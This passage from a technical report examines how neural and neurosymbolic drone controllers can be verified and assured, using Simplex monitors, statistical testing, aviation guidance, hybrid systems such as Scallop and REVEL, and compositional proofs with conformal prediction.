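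In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 control problems, including one with a quadrotor drone. Twelve numbers describe the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation, and a network with three layers of 64 neurons sends it a new command every tenth of a second. Over the five seconds analysed, the drone has to climb to about one metre and stay there. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN, split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of starting positions and velocities a hundredfold.

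No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. No controller in the 12 problems has more than 1,000 neurons, and the results are essentially the same as the year before. Every controller receives its position and speed as numbers, not camera images, so the results do not cover the part of the drone's mission that involves finding a red SUV.

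The way a network is trained also affects how long it takes to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller but only two seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

Whether a controller passes verification can depend on how the system is modelled. In one pendulum problem, the network is set up to update its command 20 times per second, and three tools proved that the pendulum reaches the required position in time. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the controller violates the specification. An engineer who modelled the drone's timing incorrectly could get a proof that is valid for the model but whose claim is false for the drone, or could reject a sound controller.

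### A monitor and a simple fallback

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a design called Simplex, in which a monitor falls back on a simple controller. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller provably keeps the drone safe. At each check, the monitor accepts the network's command only if the drone will stay safe and still be in R at the next check. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. A drone that starts in R therefore stays safe. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it holds even if the network has a trillion weights or a hidden defect.

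For the hospital's keep-out zone, the simple controller could just brake. Suppose the drone flies at no more than 15 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and checks its course every 0.2 seconds. Its position reading may be wrong by up to 20 metres. If it heads straight for the zone, the monitor must step in at a distance of

15²/(2 × 5) + 15 × 0.2 + 20 = 22.5 + 3 + 20 = 45.5 metres.

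Flying at 5 metres per second reduces the margin to 23.5 metres, nearly all of it due to the positioning error. At that speed, a better receiver would shrink the margin more than a better neural network would.

The keep-out zone is a favourable case for a monitor because the drone can get its position from satellites, without the camera. A small drone's monitor depends on a perception network to keep clear of pedestrians, so it will approve a course towards anyone the network misses. A monitor also can't detect that the drone has overlooked the red SUV, and braking wouldn't correct that mistake.

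Sometimes the fallback isn't simple either, because it needs much of the same autonomy it is supposed to replace. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning. A drone that loses its signal has to retrace its path and land by itself, close to walls and machinery, where a crash could start a fire.

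In one case, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that captures space debris, and monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that the limits of the physical hardware could interfere with requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation.

A network with a monitor belongs in the end-to-end baseline, because engineers can add the monitor without changing how the network works. Strictly speaking, the combination is a hybrid, because an explicit rule sometimes determines the output.

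### Counting failures

Statistical evidence needs neither a model of the network nor a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels. Someone only has to recognise a failure when it happens. The earlier calculation for 1,000 missions works for any number n of independent runs. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5%, where p is the failure rate per run, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p that means

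p ≈ 3/n.

After n runs without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three").

Testing for rare failures takes a long time. To show that the drone crashes less than once in 100,000 flight hours, its operators need 300,000 hours without a crash. Ten drones flying day and night would take almost three and a half years. A single crash would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. If the engineers retrain the network halfway through, then strictly speaking, the earlier hours count only for the old version.

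The runs must also be independent. If the drone flew 1,000 missions, 50 in each of 20 districts, and missions in the same district tend to succeed or fail together, then the evidence is closer to 20 runs than to 1,000. With 20 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

The best-known record of this kind belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver in four US cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence about injuries, even though it comes from the manufacturer, but it covers too few miles to show whether the death rate is also lower. People die on US roads at a rate of roughly one per 80 million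 miles, and even zero deaths over 56.7 million miles would only show a rate below one per 19 million.

Waymo's software is not strictly end to end. In December 2025 the company described large networks that it can train together, with error signals passing through the whole system. But those networks also output explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the routes they propose. The cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Waymo's record therefore shows that a mostly learned system can be assured statistically, but not that a single network without intermediate steps would do as well.

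The military also couldn't easily copy the method. Waymo collected its miles on public roads in the cities where it operates, but a drone for urban warfare can't accumulate millions of representative hours before it is first used in combat.

### What aviation guidance asks for

Conventional aviation software standards expect developers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for a weight in a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute, in which the developer defines the conditions in which the component will operate and shows that the training and test data cover them. The developer also controls the training process and verifies both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft.

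Formal verification can supply part of this evidence. Collins Aerospace, one of ANSR's teams, contributed to the competition three networks that use sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Some specifications require the estimate to stay within an expected range, and others require it to move in the right direction as the readings change. Engineers can write such specifications because the readings have physical meanings. α,β-CROWN settled all 62 problems.

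In November 2025 EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the draft covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A drone that searches a district by itself would go beyond both. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it will at first limit how critical an AI system may be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Applicants must also assess the risks, including new types of hazard specific to AI.

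The draft doesn't give hybrids an easier route. It applies to supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will later extend it to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI. A hybrid's learned component would presumably face the same demands as any other network. Its reasoning component may also need new guidance, because it draws its own inferences from a knowledge base instead of following steps that programmers wrote out, as conventional code does. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes knowledge representation and reasoning among the technologies that require guidance.

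The industry's own standard has a similar scope. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, concerns aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026.

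EASA regulates civil aviation, so none of this applies to US military drones, but it shows how regulators with long experience of certifying aircraft approach the problem. They have started with learned components in limited roles and left systems that combine learning with reasoning for later.

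## How are neural networks and symbolic reasoning combined?

Every system that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning gives engineers something to read besides the network's weights, such as a rule, a program or a plan. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) describes two existing ways to classify these systems. The first, by computer scientist Henry Kautz, has six types, including networks that pass their results to a symbolic reasoner and networks with a reasoner embedded inside them. The second groups systems by which part assists the other. A network can narrow a reasoner's search, a reasoner can supply knowledge to a network that makes the final decision, or the two can alternate.

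Sorting hybrid systems by where they use symbols is more useful for assurance, because this placement determines what an analyst can check. The symbols can process the network's output, provide a verified substitute for the network, model the scene in front of a camera, form a new program for each request, or determine a drone's actions from a list of facts.

### A network that feeds a logic program

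Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, write this design as

P(M(x)) = y

where x is the input, such as a photo, M is a network that turns it into symbols with probabilities, and P is a program that derives the answer y from the symbols.

M is hard to train because often only y has a label. For example, a flight record might show that a drone reached the right vehicle, but not which objects in each frame were vehicles. To adjust M, the training software has to calculate how a small change in M(x) would change y. In an ordinary logic program, a small change usually has no effect, because every statement is either true or false.

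Scallop, a programming language from the University of Pennsylvania, gets around this by reasoning with probabilities. It is based on Datalog, a database language of if-then rules (Li, Huang and Naik, *Scallop*, 2023). In the paper's maze game, one rule extends any path by one cell if no enemy is there. The rule applies to its own results, so it covers mazes of any size. The neural network processes each cell and supplies facts such as "the player is in cell (2, 3), with probability 0.96".

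A proof, in this setting, is a set of facts that is enough to establish a conclusion. Take a program that adds two handwritten digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. For the first digit, the network gives these values probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. For the second, it gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Three proofs lead to a sum of 2:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
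| 2 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

The probability that the sum is 2 is therefore 0.59. To save time, Scallop can keep only the k most probable proofs of each conclusion. With k = 1, it keeps only the proof 1 + 1 and calculates 0.56. Richards and colleagues place Scallop between DeepProbLog, an older system that covers every proof, and systems that estimate the answer from random samples.

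Scallop stores each probability together with its rates of change, a pair known as a dual number. Two such pairs multiply as

(a, a′) × (b, b′) = (ab, a′b + ab′).

For the proof 1 + 1, the value is 0.56. It changes at a rate of 0.7 with the probability that the first digit is 1, and at a rate of 0.8 with the probability that the second is 1. Raising the 0.8 to 0.81 would therefore raise 0.56 to 0.567. The training software then applies the chain rule,

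∂y/∂θ = ∂y/∂r × ∂r/∂θ,

where r stands for the network's output probabilities and θ for its weights. If the label for this pair of pictures is 2, the software shifts the weights in the direction that makes a sum of 2 more probable.

The value of k affects what the network learns. When all three proofs are used, the network also gets a weak signal in favour of 2 + 0 and 0 + 2. With k = 1 it doesn't, so training pushes it towards reading two 1s even if the pictures show a 2 and a 0. Other examples usually correct this, because the same digits appear in other sums.

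Scallop can add the probabilities of these three proofs because a digit has only one value, but proofs often overlap. For example, a drone might reach a square through street A and then either alley B or alley C. If the street and both alleys are each independently clear with probability 0.9, each route has a probability of 0.81, and adding them would give 1.62. The correct probability that at least one route is clear is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.891, which counts street A only once. This calculation is called weighted model counting, and the time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of proofs, which is the main reason to keep k small.

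A small k can also make a program underestimate danger. If a program concludes "someone is on the route" from any one of ten faint, independent detections, each with a 5% chance of being a person, the true probability is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With k = 3, the program would calculate 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%. An engineer could avoid this by instead writing a rule that the route is clear if all ten detections are false. That conclusion has a single proof, so even k = 1 gives the correct probability, 60%.

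In this design, an analyst can examine both the rules and the facts that pass from the network to the program. Li and colleagues checked those facts by hand and found that most errors came from the networks. In a task about family relationships, for example, the language model extracted only 85% of the relationships correctly.

### A learned policy with a verified substitute

REVEL, one of the early results that encouraged DARPA, uses symbolic reasoning alongside a neural network. It addresses a problem with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error: a drone might hit many walls before it learns to avoid them.

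*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) builds on the Simplex design. Its method, REVEL, uses a simple policy called a shield as the fallback and keeps improving the shield while the network learns.

The monitor accepts the network's action only if every state that could follow it lies in an invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe ones. The shield keeps the drone inside this set even in the worst case.

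For example, a drone flies towards a wall 10 metres away. Its state, x, is the distance it has covered, and wind can shift it by up to half a metre per step. The shield moves it by 0.5 × (8 − x) metres, and φ is the range from 0 to 9. At x = 9 the shield moves the drone back half a metre, so the worst gust only returns it to 9. If the network proposes a one-metre advance from x = 7, the drone ends up at 8.5 at most, and the monitor accepts the move. From x = 8 the same advance could take it to 9.5, which is outside φ, so the shield takes over and the drone hovers.

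This refusal was unnecessary. The range from 0 to 9.9 is also a valid invariant for the same shield, and it would have allowed the move. A poorly chosen shield or invariant holds the network back, so REVEL revises both in a loop:

1. Engineers write a first shield and prove that it is safe.
2. REVEL "lifts" the shield by training a network to imitate it.
3. It improves the network with gradient updates. The shield and the invariant stay the same, so the combined policy remains safe whatever the network learns.
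4. It "projects" the improved policy back into symbols. This means finding a new shield that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible and that a verifier can still prove safe.
5. It returns to step 2 with the new shield and invariant.

The shield is a list of linear formulas, each with a region of states where it applies. To refine the shield, REVEL splits a region in two, fits a formula to each half, and restricts the formulas to ranges that the verifier has proved safe. REVEL never has to verify the network, which saves a great deal of time because the best tools of 2020 could not verify any of the benchmark networks within half an hour.

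Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on 10 control problems. Two learning methods without such proofs, DDPG and CPO, each broke the safety rules during training in eight of the 10, although CPO was designed for safe learning. REVEL performed about as well as or better than DDPG in seven problems and outperformed a fixed shield in four. In a car-following problem, the cars controlled by the trained DDPG and CPO policies hit the car in front. The fixed shield made its car slow down early, while REVEL's car closed the gap faster and slowed down later without crashing.

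REVEL gives an analyst a list of formulas and an invariant, both much easier to check than a network. But the proofs hold only for the worst-case models, which the researchers built by hand, using straight-line bounds in place of curves.

### Scene models written as programs

3DP3, the other early result, models how a scene produces an image. Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2021), in *3DP3*, wrote a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices, to generate tabletop scenes. It picks objects, decides which ones rest on others, places them, and renders what a depth camera would record. To interpret a real image, the software searches for scenes that would probably have produced it:

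1. A detector identifies the objects, although in the tests the researchers supplied the list.
2. A network can provide a first guess of each object's position and orientation.
3. The software proposes a change, such as moving a clamp slightly or resting it on a box instead of treating it as separate.
4. It renders the new scene, compares the result with the camera's data, and accepts or rejects the change at random, favouring scenes that fit both the data and the model's assumptions.
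5. It repeats the last two steps many times.

The search follows Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a scene given an image is proportional to P(scene) × P(image | scene). In the earlier example of the SUV on a fourth-floor roof, the image might fit the roof five times as well as the street behind the building. If the model treats SUVs as a thousand times less likely on the roof than on the street, the odds still favor the street by 200 to 1. An analyst can find that factor of a thousand in the program and challenge it.

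On 2,949 real images, 3DP3 started with estimates from a neural network called DenseFusion and corrected many of them. It located 93% of bowls to within half a centimetre, compared with 50% for DenseFusion alone, and 68% of large clamps, compared with 25%. It did worse than DenseFusion on tuna cans, locating 81% compared with 91%. In synthetic images where a box of crackers was partly out of view, 3DP3 located the box to within a centimetre 60% of the time, compared with 1% for DenseFusion.

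An analyst can also inspect 3DP3's conclusion about a scene, for example that a clamp is lying flat on a box, and render it to compare with the camera image. Gothoskar and colleagues proved that the search's changes to which object rests on which are consistent with the model's probabilities. The proof doesn't establish how long the search must run or that real scenes resemble the model, which allows solid objects to overlap.

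### A new program for each request

A language model can also write the symbolic part. In ViperGPT (2023), by Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick of Columbia University, a language model receives a question about an image and a list of functions it may use. It writes a short Python program that calls vision models, and ordinary software runs the program. For the request "find a red SUV with nobody near it", the program might do the following:

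1. Call a detector to find every SUV.
2. Ask a vision model whether each one is red.
3. Call the detector again to find people.
4. Discard any SUV with a person within 10 metres.

An operator can read this program before it runs and object to the language model's choice of 10 metres. Software could also reject programs that call forbidden functions. But the next request produces a new program, so a proof about this one is of little use later. Engineers would have to either prove properties of every program the system may run or build a checker that examines each one in flight.

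The design needs no joint training because it assembles existing networks. Language models now write code far more reliably than in 2023, so a program that crashes is less of a concern than one that runs but is based on a misreading of the request. Stein and colleagues' hybrid avoids that problem because people write the program and a large model only supplies its symbols. However, someone has to write a program in advance for each kind of task.

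### Rules that choose the actions

In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) leave every decision about the mission to explicit rules. They use answer set programming, a kind of logic programming suited to exceptions and missing information. Most of its solvers first replace the variables in each rule with every possible object. In a scene with 1,000 objects, a rule with three variables would have a billion versions. The s(CASP) system instead works backwards from a question and considers only the rules relevant to it.

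In each cycle, the software converts the drone's surroundings into facts and queries the rules for an action, which the drone then takes. One group of rules identifies actions that would advance the task, and another determines which actions are legal. The answer comes with a justification tree, which lists the rules and facts behind it. If the first group identifies no actions, the system picks from all the legal ones, so only the legality rules prevent harm.

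The agent completed five kinds of task in a simulated city, running on a laptop:

| Task | Whole task (seconds) | Average action, including reasoning (seconds) | Reasoning per action (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an object | 31.2 | 10.4 | 1.26 |
| Look for debris on a building | 34.0 | 8.5 | 1.27 |
| Find vehicles in a no-driving zone | 32.6 | 10.9 | 1.24 |
| Spray garden beds | 22.5 | 7.5 | 1.32 |
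| Deliver an object | 39.0 | 7.8 | 1.28 |

A 1.3-second delay matters little when the drone is choosing which building to inspect. But at 15 metres per second, the drone covers about 20 metres in that time, so it needs a faster layer to avoid collisions. Kimbrell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may be too slow to react to falling debris or fast vehicles.

They also tested navigation, interaction with objects and legality separately, in ten scenarios each, and found no errors. With ten scenarios per test, each could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

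The agent's decisions are correct only relative to its rules and facts, although the paper describes them as guaranteed to be correct. In these tests, the facts came directly from the simulator, so no network could misread an image. The agent also treats a constraint as absent when evidence for it is missing. For example, one rule forbids spraying a garden bed when someone is close to it. If perception missed a person near the bed, the drone would spray, and the justification tree would record that nobody was there.

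An engineer could reduce this risk by requiring positive evidence that the area is clear, since s(CASP) distinguishes "not known to be true" from "known to be false". The drone would then not spray whenever its view was blocked. An investigator could also see from the tree which assumption to question.

### Who writes the rules?

People wrote most of the symbolic parts of these systems, and the programs are short. In Li and colleagues' tests, the digit tasks take two lines of Scallop, and a program that answers questions about rendered shapes takes 51. The maze game's 31-line program contains the game's rules, which helps explain why the hybrid needed 50 training games while an end-to-end network needed 50,000. Engineers would have to work out such rules themselves for a city district.

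Even a short rule can be wrong. To illustrate their notation, Kimbrell and colleagues define an unsafe location as follows:

unsafe(X) :- on_fire(X), no_fly_zone(X).

The comma in the rule means "and", so a no-fly zone counts as unsafe only if it is also on fire. An engineer needs two separate rules to cover either danger. The rule is only an example in the paper's background section, but participants in Siu and colleagues' study often approved similar faulty rules.

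Some systems learn part of their symbolic knowledge. REVEL derives new shields from the network's behaviour, and 3DP3 learns an object's shape from five depth images. Scallop can learn how much weight to give possible facts such as "a father's mother is a grandmother". Engineers write less of this knowledge by hand, but they have more to check because a learned rule may reflect a quirk of the data.

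### How the cost of reasoning grows

In Scallop, the cost depends heavily on how many proofs the program keeps. The table gives the average time for one pass through the training data:

| Task | k = 3 (seconds) | k = 10 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 72 | 185 |
| Add three digits | 71 | 1,430 |
| Add four digits | 77 | 4,329 |
| Evaluate a handwritten formula | 120 | 8,435 |

Adding a fourth digit barely increases the time when k = 3 but triples it when k = 10. DeepProbLog, which keeps every proof, took 40 days on 4,000 examples of the four-digit task.

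In *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly*, Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024) sped up symbolic reasoning by translating answer set programs into graphs that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. Going from two digits to four, each from 0 to 9, raises the number of combinations from 100 to 10,000. With SLASH, a system that used a conventional solver, this increased the time for one pass through the training data from 24 seconds to almost 52 minutes. With the new solver, the time rose from 5 seconds to 35, at about the same accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of network outputs that the rules combine.

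The same solver mapped where a drone may fly over Paris in under an hour, combining aviation rules with uncertain map data at 42 million points, two metres apart. The researchers extrapolated that SLASH would have needed more than five days and ProbLog, an older system, more than seven. Operators could compute such a map before take-off, which would avoid most of the delay in flight. They couldn't map people and vehicles in advance, because their positions are unknown until the drone detects them.

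This growth also occurs in scene models. In 3DP3, n objects can rest on one another or stand separately in (n + 1)^(n − 1) ways, which is 1,296 for five objects and 2.4 billion for ten, not counting their positions. 3DP3 samples from these possibilities instead of listing them, but it still ran about 20 times slower than DenseFusion.

REVEL's heaviest computation happens during training. In eight of its 10 problems, building safe shields took an average of 87% of the training time. In one of them, a two-dimensional driving task with noise, building the shields took seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. In flight, the monitor only has to check one proposed action at a time.

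### Which designs are deeply integrated?

DARPA wanted ANSR's algorithms to "deeply integrate" symbolic reasoning with learning from data. According to the program announcement quoted in MeriTalk, the systems should start from prior knowledge, learn both statistical and symbolic knowledge, and adapt what they have learned.

REVEL comes closest to the description because its network and symbolic shield both change, and each shapes the other. Scallop fits part of it, since its rules determine how the network learns, but people usually write those rules and they stay fixed. 3DP3 integrates its network and scene model while it runs. The scene model corrects the network's estimates, but those corrections don't retrain the network.

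The s(CASP) agent and ViperGPT are ordinary modular systems, in which finished components pass results to each other. NEUSIS, the search-drone system from ANSR's Monash University team, is also largely modular, with separate components for perception, a world model and planning. An engineer can replace a module or test it alone, which may be more useful than joint training for many missions.

Deep integration during training doesn't necessarily make the finished system hard to analyse. A trained Scallop system is a network that feeds a fixed program, which engineers can study separately. REVEL produces a network, a monitor and a shield, and its safety proof doesn't depend on the network. 3DP3 is harder to analyse because its output depends jointly on the network's first guess, the scene model and the number of search steps.

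## What can be proved about a combined system?

REVEL avoids much of the difficulty of proving things about a hybrid system because Anderson and colleagues verify only its shield, which can override the network. This approach helps less with a drone that navigates by camera, because its shield would depend on a network to locate the drone. A proof about the shield would then have to include some statement about that network.

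### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted the assurance teams to first translate the hybrid system into a form that formal tools can analyse. They would then check that form against the mission's specification, map the assured region, where the proof holds, and estimate the risk outside it.

The specification can change with every mission. The keep-out zone might surround a hospital one day and a school the next, so a proof that takes an engineer three months would be finished too late. The teams can enlarge the assured region by relaxing the specification or by changing the system itself.

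In Phase 1, DARPA let the teams demonstrate safe manoeuvring "while assuming perfect perception". This is a sensible start, but a small proof shows how much the safety of the manoeuvring depends on that assumption.

### A proof for the keep-out zone

Suppose an opponent is jamming satellite positioning, and a network works out the drone's position by matching camera images to a map. To prove that the drone stays out of the hospital zone, engineers give each component a contract, a statement of what it must achieve:

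- Perception places the zone's boundary within 2 metres of where it really is, relative to the drone.
- The planner keeps every point of the route at least 5 metres from the estimated boundary.
- The controller keeps the drone within 1 metre of the route.

The real boundary can be up to 2 metres closer to the route than the estimate, which leaves 3 metres. The drone can be up to 1 metre closer to the boundary than its route, which leaves 2. At every moment, therefore,

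distance to the zone ≥ 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 metres.

This covers every possible route and a zone of any shape. Engineers can prove from the planner's code that it meets its contract. They can prove the same for the controller by reachability analysis, assuming the wind stays within a set limit. They have no such proof for perception, so they must measure how often it fails to meet its contract.

Suppose it does so in one frame in 1,000, and the drone takes 300 frames to pass the hospital. The union bound, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fail, gives

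P(at least one bad frame) ≤ 300 × 0.001 = 0.3.

So even with a flawless proof, perception that is accurate in 99.9% of frames guarantees only a 70% chance of success. Lowering the bound on failure to 0.01 requires perception that breaks its contract in at most 0.01/300 of frames, or one in 30,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 90,000 independent frames without a violation, and successive frames from one flight are far from independent.

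The union bound is pessimistic because it holds however the errors are related. If they were independent, the probability of at least one bad frame would be 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%. If they all fell in the same flights, so that one flight in 1,000 had nothing but bad frames and the rest had none, it would be 0.1%. A bad frame also doesn't necessarily put the drone over the hospital, since the 2 metres to spare allow for a position error of up to 4 metres. These refinements all concern perception. The proof about the planner is finished, and the mission's risk now depends almost entirely on the network.

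### Measuring perception flight by flight

Engineers can get a better figure by treating a whole flight as one sample. Suppose they fly past the hospital 99 times and record the largest position error in each flight. If the next flight comes from the same mix of conditions, each of the 100 flights is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the new flight's error exceeds all of the previous 99 is therefore at most 1%. This method is called conformal prediction. If the largest error so far was 2 metres, the keep-out proof holds for the next flight with a probability of at least 99%. Applying the same method to each frame separately, with an allowance of 0.01/300 per frame, would take 29,999 flights.

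The drawback is that a single bad moment sets the bound for the whole flight. If the camera image blurred during one fast turn and the error reached 6 metres, a 5-metre margin would no longer be enough anywhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by dividing the system's possible states into regions, such as slow and fast flight, and calculating a separate bound for each. The regions share the total allowance, so four regions with 0.25% each would need at least 399 flights through every region, still far fewer than 29,999.

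A search procedure chooses the regions, favouring tight bounds in states that the system visits often and early in the run, because early errors have longer to grow. Reachability analysis then calculates the sets of states the system could reach under the worst error allowed in each region. Geng and colleagues prove that if the error bounds hold with at least 99% probability, the real path stays inside these sets with at least the same probability. They tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases the sets were much smaller than those from an earlier method whose bounds varied with time instead of state.

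Like other test evidence, the guarantee holds only for flights that resemble the calibration flights. If a new planner, even a better one, sends the drone along different routes, the camera gets different views and the engineers have to collect data from new calibration flights. The evidence for perception therefore depends on the planner, although the contracts make the two look separate.

### Mapping the assured region

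In the keep-out proof, the assured region consists of the conditions in which the position and tracking errors add up to no more than 5 metres. Suppose the bound on position error is 2 metres by day, 3.5 at dusk and 6 at night, while the bound on tracking error is 1 metre in light wind and 2 in strong wind. The guaranteed distance from the zone is then:

| | Light wind | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|
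| Day | 2 metres | 1 metre |
| Dusk | 0.5 metres | No guarantee |
| Night | No guarantee | No guarantee |

If 70% of missions take place by day, 20% at dusk and 10% at night, and a quarter of each have strong wind, the assured region covers 85% of expected missions. Within that region, the error bounds might fail in 1% of flights. The proof doesn't cover the other 15%, so the guaranteed limit on the overall failure rate is 0.85 × 1% + 15%, or almost 16%. If tests showed a 5% failure rate for the missions outside the region, the overall estimate would fall to 1.6%, with nearly half of it still coming from those missions.

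Widening the planner's margin to 6 metres would bring dusk with strong wind into the assured region and raise the region's share to 90%. The drone would then have to make longer detours and might no longer fit down some streets.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates such regions for systems whose perception accuracy varies with the conditions. One case is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones, so an average over both would misstate its accuracy in either condition.

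For each condition, they therefore build a table of how often the network gives each answer in each true state. They combine this table with the controller and the equations of motion to form a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current one. The network's size doesn't affect the analysis, because the table replaces the network.

The analysis can then run backwards from an acceptable risk. Let bᵢ be the probability that an aircraft starting in state i strays too far from the centreline, and xᵢ the probability that it starts there. If ε is the highest acceptable risk, the assured region contains every set of starting probabilities for which

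x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + … ≤ ε.

Suppose the risk is 0.2% when an aircraft starts on the centreline, 0.8% when it starts one metre away and 5% when it starts three metres away, and the limit is 1%. An aircraft that always starts within a metre of the centreline meets the limit. An aircraft that starts on the centreline 90% of the time and three metres away the other 10% also meets it, because its average risk is 0.68%. But an operator who can see that the aircraft is three metres off should not rely on that average.

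Watson and colleagues can also chain conditions, such as a bright stretch followed by a dark one, and bound the risk when nobody knows the order in advance. A drone that flies in and out of shadow would need this.

The model's main weakness is that it treats perception errors as independent of one another. Suppose the network is wrong 10% of the time, and five wrong headings in a row take the aircraft off course. Under the model, the probability that five particular frames are all wrong is 1 in 100,000. But if a smear on the lens causes the errors, the first makes the rest almost certain, and the real probability could be close to 10%.

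### Verifying the network and the rules as one function

Engineers can also attach the rules to the network and verify the two together, instead of replacing the network with a bound or a table. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) does this for hybrids that reason with probabilities, as Scallop does. The method checks whether small changes to the input pixels can change the conclusion.

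In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Therefore

P(rule holds) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × P(no red light) × P(no car in front).

If the networks give probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. Suppose bound propagation shows that small pixel changes can move the probability of braking between 0.6 and 0.8, of a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and of a car between 0.7 and 0.9. Minimizing each term separately gives a lower bound of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. The true minimum is 0.612, because the probability of accelerating can't be 0.2 when the probability of braking is 0.6. The lower bound is still above the 0.5 threshold that Manginas and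 colleagues use, so it is enough to count the image as robust.

Finding the exact minimum is much harder in general. It always lies at a corner, where every probability takes its lowest or highest value, but n probabilities have 2^n corners. Checking one corner requires a weighted model count, the same slow calculation that Scallop shortens by keeping only a few proofs. Manginas and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means that it combines a hard search with a hard count at each step. Software can do most of the counting once, in advance, by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. It must still search the corners, so Manginas and colleagues use approximate bounds.

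The approximation loses little precision. In a test on sums of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.001, the approximate method proved 90.6% of sums of two digits robust, the same share as a method that handled the rules exactly. For sums of five digits, the approximate method proved 76.7% robust and the exact method 78.3%. When the changes were ten times larger, the exact method did not finish any five-digit sum in 72 hours, although it could use up to 1,024 processor threads and the approximate method used one.

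The driving test used frames from real dashcam videos, and the networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate. Each proof took less than a tenth of a second, but the share of robust images fell quickly as the permitted pixel changes grew:

| Largest pixel change | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. The method could therefore prove nothing about changes a quarter of that size. Such changes still might not fool the networks, since the bounds are loose and nobody had trained the networks to be easy to verify. Manginas and colleagues expect such training to help a great deal. The rules were a tiny part of this system, and making them exact left the results almost unchanged, so the difficulty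 was in the networks.

The property is also weaker than it sounds, because the tool proves only that the two networks' outputs agree with the rule, not that those outputs are correct. Suppose both networks miss a red light, giving it a probability of 0.01, and also give 0.01 to a car in front and 0.99 to accelerating. The rule then holds with a probability of 0.98, and the image could pass verification while the car drives through the light.

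### Behaviour trees with a network inside

Engineers often write a drone's top-level decision logic as a behaviour tree. Several times a second, the software starts at the root and works through the branches in order. Some nodes try options until one works, and others carry out steps until one fails. The leaves, which can contain neural networks, check conditions or take actions.

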